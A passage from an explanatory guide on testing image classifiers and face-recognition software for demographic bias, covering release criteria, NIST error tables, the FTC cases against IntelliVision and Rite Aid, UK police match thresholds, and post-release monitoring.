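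The main danger is that people who want to release a model will look for evidence that supports the claim and stop when every box is full. The right-hand column is a partial safeguard, particularly if someone outside the team fills it in. The choice of claim also matters. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), safety requirements in AMLAS are always based on the model's performance and robustness. An app can stereotype women even if every label is correct. To include that hazard in a case of this kind, the photo company would first have to turn it into a measurable requirement, such as a limit on the difference in job labels.

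### Starting from the decision

A sound report is of little use if it arrives after the decision or covers the wrong question. The Department of Defense's testing guidebook recommends a table, called an Integrated Decision Support Key, that lists a project's main decisions and the test data each will require. The programme manager draws it up early, in consultation with the chief tester and chief engineer, and keeps it up to date. Part of the photo company's version might look like this:

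| Decision | Results needed | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to buy a set of training photos | Check for duplicates and missing groups | Once |
| Which model to develop further | Results for every slice, from several models | For each new model |
| What score threshold to use | Insulting labels and missed people at ten thresholds | For each new model |
| Whether to release | Full suite, red-team findings and retests | For each release |
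| Whether to withdraw a released version | User complaints and checks on new photos | Continuously |

The last column distinguishes between one-off, repeated and near-continuous tests, as the guidebook advises. Teams usually train several models before one is good enough, so a schedule with only one round of testing will probably be wrong.

The guidebook also recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Engineers can describe an aircraft's limits in terms of altitude, speed and weather, and its behaviour usually changes smoothly within those limits. A classifier's failures may be scattered among conditions that it otherwise handles well, which makes them hard to describe briefly to a decision-maker. "Children hanging from climbing frames in poor light" is a better description than "Cluster 14" because a head of product can picture it and support staff can recognise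 it in a complaint.

Testers also need to check that the reported metric reflects what users want. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical weapons detector whose developers are rewarded for catching every attack. Training will push the detector towards more false alarms, perhaps so many that nobody can use it. A report that gave only the detection rate would make this detector look excellent.

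Buyers may have no right to check the supplier's figures. According to the guidebook, standard contract language about "data" may not cover the data used to train and test a model, and "software" may not cover the model itself. A school district that wants to test a weapon detector on its own footage, or see the photos behind an advertised error rate, should write those rights into the contract before signing.

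### NIST's tables for face matching

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes some of the most useful comparisons of demographic error rates. They cover face matching, but results for image classifiers could be reported in the same form. For its 2019 report, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. It found that most of them performed differently across demographic groups, but that the results depended on the algorithm, the application and the data.

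NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has a row for each algorithm that developers have submitted. One table covers false matches, in which the software mistakes two people for the same person. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that this happens in 3 of every 100,000 comparisons overall. It then reports the lowest and highest group rates, the ratio between them and several other measures of inequality. The groups combine five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Each comparison is between two people in the same group, which is a harder test than comparing people at random.

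Every algorithm is tested the same way at the same overall error rate, so a buyer can compare them fairly. Each row also has a submission date, which matters because algorithms change. In slides tracking one developer's error rate from 2017 to 2026, Grother of NIST shows lasting improvement but warns of the risk of using an old algorithm. A good result for a developer's latest submission does not guarantee that the version in a product a police force bought years ago performs as well.

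NIST also explains what may cause the errors. Failures to match two photos of the same person depend strongly on image quality, and bad lighting can make them more common for people with dark skin. False matches can differ between groups even when the photos are good, for example because the training set contained too few people from one group. A buyer might address the first problem with better lighting, but the second probably requires a different algorithm.

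Reporting both the rates and the ratio prevents readers from relying on whichever suits them. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* discusses an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. The association, which represents the industry, emphasises that even the higher rate is low. That may be true for unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison. But if police compared a photo of a Black woman with those of 10,000 other Black women at the same threshold, they should expect about ten false matches. (Police would normally use a stricter threshold, and some search software doesn't work by separate comparisons.)

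The photo company could publish a similar table for every version of its labeller, showing the worst group's rate on the same hidden test photos and the ratio of that rate to the best group's.

### IntelliVision's claim of "zero" bias

In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against IntelliVision Technologies, which sells facial recognition software (FTC, 2024). The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for its claims that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and performed with zero gender or racial bias. In announcing the final order, the FTC also alleged that the company had falsely claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, and that it lacked adequate support for its claim that photos or videos couldn't fool the system.

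The trade publication Biometric Update, in *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, reports that IntelliVision's training images showed about 100,000 people, and that results from NIST's tests undermined the company's other claims. IntelliVision settled, so no court has tested these allegations. The FTC's order forbids the company to misrepresent its software's accuracy or its performance for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. According to Quartz, the company must also have "competent and reliable" testing to support any claims about its technology.

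No test of ordinary size could have supported a claim of zero bias. Suppose a company compares 100,000 pairs of photos of different people in each of two groups and finds no false matches in either. The true rates could still differ tenfold. If they were 0.2 and 2 in 100,000, there would be about an 11% chance of finding no false matches in either group. A company could instead report the worst group's error rate, its ratio to the best group's rate, the model version, the match threshold and the test used. These details are less appealing in an advertisement, but a buyer or regulator can check them.

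### A one-page report

Here is what the photo company's testers might send the head of product. The engineers have fixed the fault that the red team found in children's photos, and the testers have rerun the whole test suite on the new version. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Item | Photo labeller, version 7 |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | At most 1 in 100,000 photos that show a person and no animal will get an animal label, if users' photos are no harder than the test photos. |
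| **Tests run** | Full safety suite on the exact files for release, three weeks of red-teaming on the previous build, and a retest of the fix. |
| **Worst slices** | Accusing labels such as "thief": 8 in 100,000 photos of darker-skinned people, against 2 in 100,000 of lighter-skinned people. Finding people in searches: 98.4% of 10,000 photos of wheelchair users (minimum 98%). |
| **Severe failures found** | One, at level 4: animal labels on 14 of 200 photos of children hanging from climbing frames in poor light. |
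| **Fixes retested** | No animal labels in 300 new photos of this kind, or in the suite's 300,000 photos of people. |
| **Upper bounds (95%)** | Animal labels: 1 in 100,000 overall, 1 in 17,000 in each skin-tone group, and 1 in 100 for children on climbing frames in poor light. Accusing labels on darker-skinned people: 14 in 100,000. |
| **Untested** | People in religious dress, phones released since the spring, and attackers who have a copy of the model. |
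| **Residual risk** | Up to 1,000 people a day could get an animal label, including up to 20 children on climbing frames. Accusing labels may exceed the company's limit of 10 in 100,000 for darker-skinned people. |
| **Decision needed by Friday** | Either release to 1% of users with accusing labels hidden, or delay the release and collect more photos of darker-skinned people. |

The entry on accusing labels is easy to misread without its upper bound. The measured rate of 8 in 100,000 is within the limit of 10, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14. If the rate stays at 8, the testers will need about 700,000 photos of darker-skinned people, seven times as many as they have, to lower the upper bound to 10. The head of product can weigh the cost of those photos against the drawbacks of hiding a few labels.

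If the testers had instead reported that version 7 was 95% accurate, the head of product couldn't have told whether the engineers had stopped the classifier from giving children animal labels. Correcting the 140 or so of these labels a day would raise accuracy by only 0.00014 percentage points. The figure also wouldn't have shown that nobody had tested photos of people in religious dress.

One page can't include all the evidence, so each entry should link to the test log, the photos and the name of the person who checked them. A member of the risk committee who doubts the figure for children can then check whether the 300 retest photos show children hanging from climbing frames in poor light.

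## How the release decision is made

A release criterion is a result, set in advance, that a model must achieve before its developer releases it. The photo company's criterion for accusing labels such as "thief" allows them on at most 10 in 100,000 photos in any slice. In version 7's tests, the rate for darker-skinned people was 8 in 100,000, with an upper bound of 14. Nobody recorded whether the limit applies to the measured rate or the upper bound, so it is unclear whether the model passed.

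When people decide how to interpret a test limit before the test, they don't yet know which interpretation will support the decision they want. After the test, someone who wants to release on Friday will say that a result of 8 is below the limit of 10. That may be a sensible interpretation, but if the result had been 11, the same person could have argued that the limit was only approximate.

A release criterion should specify the metric, the data slices, the exact model and threshold, which figure counts, and what happens if the model fails. It should also set a minimum for usefulness, or the company may discover too late that the only safe setting makes the product worthless. The company can override a criterion that turns out to be badly designed, but it should record who decided, why, and when the override expires, and keep the failed result on file.

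### The options and their costs

The head of product has more choices than releasing version 7 or scrapping it:

| Option | What the photo company would do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Give everyone version 7 as tested | Up to 1,000 people a day could get an animal label |
| Raise a threshold | Show accusing labels only at very high scores | Searches miss more correct results, perhaps more often for some groups |
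| Withdraw a label | Stop showing "thief" and "prisoner" | Correct uses disappear too, and the model still confuses the images |
| Restrict the use | Use the labels for private search but not in shared albums | Users lose a feature, and someone has to enforce the limit |
| Add human review | Have staff check each accusing label before users see it | Wages, delay, and strangers looking at private photos |
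| Release in stages | Start with 1% of users | Up to ten people a day could still get an animal label |
| Delay | Collect more photos and test again | Users keep the old version and its errors |

Delaying a release can do more harm than going ahead, even if delay seems more cautious. Suppose the current version puts accusing labels on 60 in 100,000 photos of darker-skinned people, and the app handles ten million such photos a day. The current version makes 6,000 of these errors daily, while version 7 would make about 800. Waiting a month would therefore add roughly 156,000 false accusations. The company could avoid most of that harm by hiding the labels in the old version while it waits, so it should consider combinations of options as well as single ones.

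Human review also protects people less than it seems to if reviewers repeat the model's mistakes, as Omnilert's reviewers did with the bag of Doritos. The company would have to measure how many false labels its reviewers catch before relying on them.

### Does withdrawing a label work?

After the 2015 incident, Google stopped its Photos app from labelling anything as a gorilla. Eight years later, The New York Times tested four companies' photo apps with 44 images. Google's app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the images included all of them. Apple's app gave the same results, except that a search for "gorilla" turned up a picture of Gorilla Tape because the word was printed on it. Both apps could find lemurs, which look much less like people.

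Google's spokesman told the paper that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who had worked with the Photos team, supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while", since few people need it and a mistake perpetuates a harmful stereotype. Her argument is strong for a label like this one. To show with 95% confidence that an app handling 100 million photos of people a day would mislabel fewer than one person a day as a gorilla, testers would need about 300 million independent photos without an error. If the company won't accept a higher error rate, no practical test can justify restoring the label.

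Critics object that withdrawing a label leaves the fault in place. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer-vision researcher at Rice University, asked how people could trust the software in other situations if the companies hadn't solved this problem. A model that confuses two kinds of image may also make the same mistake in a feature that shows no labels, such as one that groups similar pictures. And once the label is gone, outsiders can't tell whether the company has fixed the model. Google may well have fixed its own. When the paper showed a gorilla to Google Lens, an image search tool, Lens didn't name the animal but did return photos of other gorillas. Ordóñez speculated that both companies' software could now tell primates from people, and that the companies were avoiding the risk to their reputations.

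Hiding a label protects users immediately, while repairing the model takes longer, so both sides can be right. The photo company could hide "gorilla" from users but keep calculating its score in tests, so that engineers can see whether the confusion is becoming less common. It could also use a narrower fix and block animal labels only on photos that contain people. But the app would have to detect the person first, and a model that mistakes someone for a gorilla may also fail to detect a person in the photo.

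In 2020, Google Cloud's image-labelling service stopped tagging people as "man" or "woman" and began using "person". Google made the change because, it said, nobody can infer gender from appearance. More training photos wouldn't remove that objection, so the fix was to withdraw the labels.

### The UK police threshold

British police faced a similar choice over a threshold for software that matches faces rather than classifying images, and much of the evidence is public. An officer submits a photo of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV, and the software compares it with about 19 million custody photos and returns a list of possible matches. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, and a trained operator and an investigator must check any match and look for other evidence before acting on it.

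The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software, made by Cognitec, with photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photos. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, but it also returns candidates when it searches for someone who isn't in the database, and all of those are wrong. The first seven rows below show how often such a search returned at least one wrong candidate at each threshold. The last row shows how often the software found people who were in the database.

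| | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
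| Right person found, everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black women is almost 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is unreliable because the test included only 82 white women, with about ten photos each, so their 0.1% rate probably comes from a single search. The difference between Black women and Black men is much larger than chance would explain.

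A false match harms people in the database, who may become suspects, but does no direct harm to the unknown person in the submitted photo. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the photo. The laboratory calculated that if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests, using a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up about 1% of the searches and 9% of the wrong top candidates.

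At the strictest threshold, 0.90, the software made no false matches in the test, but its results were still unequal. It found 98% of the Asian people, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people who were in the database.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the laboratory's report came out, according to Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The change greatly reduced the bias, according to internal documents, but the share of searches that produced potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. After forces complained of fewer leads, the council restored the old threshold. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the order. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t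 know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later inspection, puts both the announcement of the change and its reversal in November 2024.

Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who speaks for the council on the subject, defended the reversal as the best way to protect the public from people who could cause harm (statement reproduced in Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access To Deeply Flawed Facial*). Her argument has some merit, since people can also be harmed when a search misses a violent offender. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, replied that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

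The fall from 56% to 14% can't settle the argument, because it doesn't show how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost only 1.6% of the people in the database and removed over 90% of the false matches. Police probably lost a larger share of correct matches, because CCTV pictures are often much worse than the volunteers' photos. But the police database is also about 100 times as large. If comparisons were independent, a false match rate of 0.2% against the test's 180,000 photos would become about 19% against 19 million, so many of the lost "leads" may have been innocent people. The police could have estimated how many were correct by following up a sample of searches at both settings.

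The Home Office and the police chiefs have refused to disclose the current threshold. But the Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large.

The case for accepting a low threshold depends on the people who check the matches. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* summarises the policing inspectorate's findings on those checks, published in November 2026. Some less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to confirm a match through other enquiries. A match doesn't count as evidence of identity, but about a third of officers in a Home Office survey described by Biometric Update were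 wrong or unsure about this. Inspectors couldn't establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but poor records make this weak evidence that there were none.

Besides changing the threshold, police had the option of updating their software. Their database used version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available, and the company told Biometric Update that its updates had greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

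The Home Office chose instead to replace the software with an algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias. The absence of significant bias is a poor release criterion by itself, because it is easier to meet with a smaller test. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory's test produced false matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for white women, but it had too few volunteers for the variation to be statistically significant. Requiring evidence that each group's false match rate is below a set limit would encourage larger tests.

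### What the law requires

The Public Sector Equality Duty requires British public authorities to consider how their decisions affect equality. In Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), a record of ministers' answers, Sarah Jones of the Home Office said that her department had commissioned the laboratory's tests to help police forces assure themselves that they were complying with the duty. The duty sets no maximum error rate, and HMICFRS found no comprehensive law governing police use of the technology.

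The EU's AI Act is more specific about systems it classes as high-risk, which include many biometric systems and some medical devices but probably not an ordinary photo labeller. Developers must test high-risk systems against predefined metrics and thresholds before putting them on the market, so the law in effect requires release criteria. They must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions and keep technical documentation. The Act leaves developers to justify the specific thresholds and accuracy levels. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as biometrics, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

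A company can get into legal trouble for skipping tests even where no law specifically requires them. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters without first testing its accuracy. The commission alleged that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused customers because of false matches. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

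### Who should test, and who should decide

The police case had a competent, independent tester, but the results didn't determine the setting. Police forces that wanted more leads persuaded the council to reverse its decision, while the people in the database had no say. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the ICO, the data protection regulator, its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO about the problem earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

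Police know things that a laboratory doesn't, such as the harm a missed match can do, and the photo company's engineers know which fixes are practical. Both should give evidence, but someone who doesn't gain from the release should have to approve any loosening of a criterion. At the photo company, the head of product could be free to delay or restrict a release, while only the risk committee could accept a failed test. The testers should report directly to the committee.

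An outside laboratory can't do all the testing, because results depend on where and how people use the system. Essex Police said it would use a threshold of at least 0.6 in its live face-matching system to treat groups fairly. That figure came from tests of another company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, and scores from different algorithms aren't comparable. The software Essex uses found 89% of the people on a watchlist in tests by the National Physical Laboratory. In a trial with paid actors, the working system found 50.7%. The force paused its deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

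The developer should test first because it can inspect the model and fix it cheaply. An independent tester should then check the most important claims, and the buyer should test the system in the conditions where it will be used before relying on it.

### Checking the decision after release

Monitoring after release shows whether the assumptions behind the decision were right. If version 7 goes to 1% of users and meets its claimed limit, it should put an animal label on no more than about ten people a day. If users report one such error in 100, the company should expect about 0.7 reports a week, and three or more would arrive by chance in about 3% of weeks. The company could decide before release to stop the rollout after three reports in a week, and to hide the label after a single confirmed report.

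A staged release can also supply missing evidence. The company could hide accusing labels but still compute them, and ask some users for permission to check the results. The testers need 700,000 photos of darker-skinned people. At 10,000 suitable photos a day, collecting them would take 70 days, or longer if many photos show the same people.

Waiting for reports misses errors that nobody notices. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, describe software that needs neither reports nor correct labels. It stores the model's past inputs and outputs, and raises an alarm when two similar inputs get different outputs. In symbols, for inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ and a classifier $D$, it looks for violations of this rule:

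$$d_X(x_i, x_j) \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d_Z\bigl(D(x_i), D(x_j)\bigr) \le \delta$$

Here $d_X$ measures the distance between inputs, $d_Z$ measures the distance between outputs, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are limits the user chooses. For images, the distance can be between pixels or between vectors produced by another network. The same rule can test individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get similar decisions. Suppose a parent takes ten nearly identical photos of a child on a swing, and the app labels nine "playground" and one "monkey". The monitor would flag the "monkey" photo and show a reviewer the photos it conflicts with.

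Gupta and colleagues ran the monitor on image classifiers, including some trained to resist altered images. The models with this training broke the rule less often than ordinary ones but still broke it, which is a good reason to monitor a model even after it has passed its tests. The team deliberately altered some of the images, so the violation rates don't predict how often models would break the rule in ordinary use.

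The monitor can't detect a consistent error. If the app labelled all ten photos "monkey", the labels wouldn't conflict, so the monitor wouldn't raise an alarm. Computing time is another limit, since a check can take from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. At one second each, checking one day's 100 million photos would take over 1,100 days of computing. The company would also have to store users' photos, or vectors derived from them, for comparison. It could instead monitor bursts of photos from users who agree.

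Monitoring works only if people do it. British police forces are supposed to audit 1% of their face-matching records. According to police chiefs' council figures reported in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, two forces audited the correct number and ten audited more. Seven hadn't appointed an auditor, two had auditors who couldn't get into the database, and 22 sent an incomplete return or none. The photo company should name the person who reads the reports, give them access before launch, and let them withdraw a label without waiting for a meeting.
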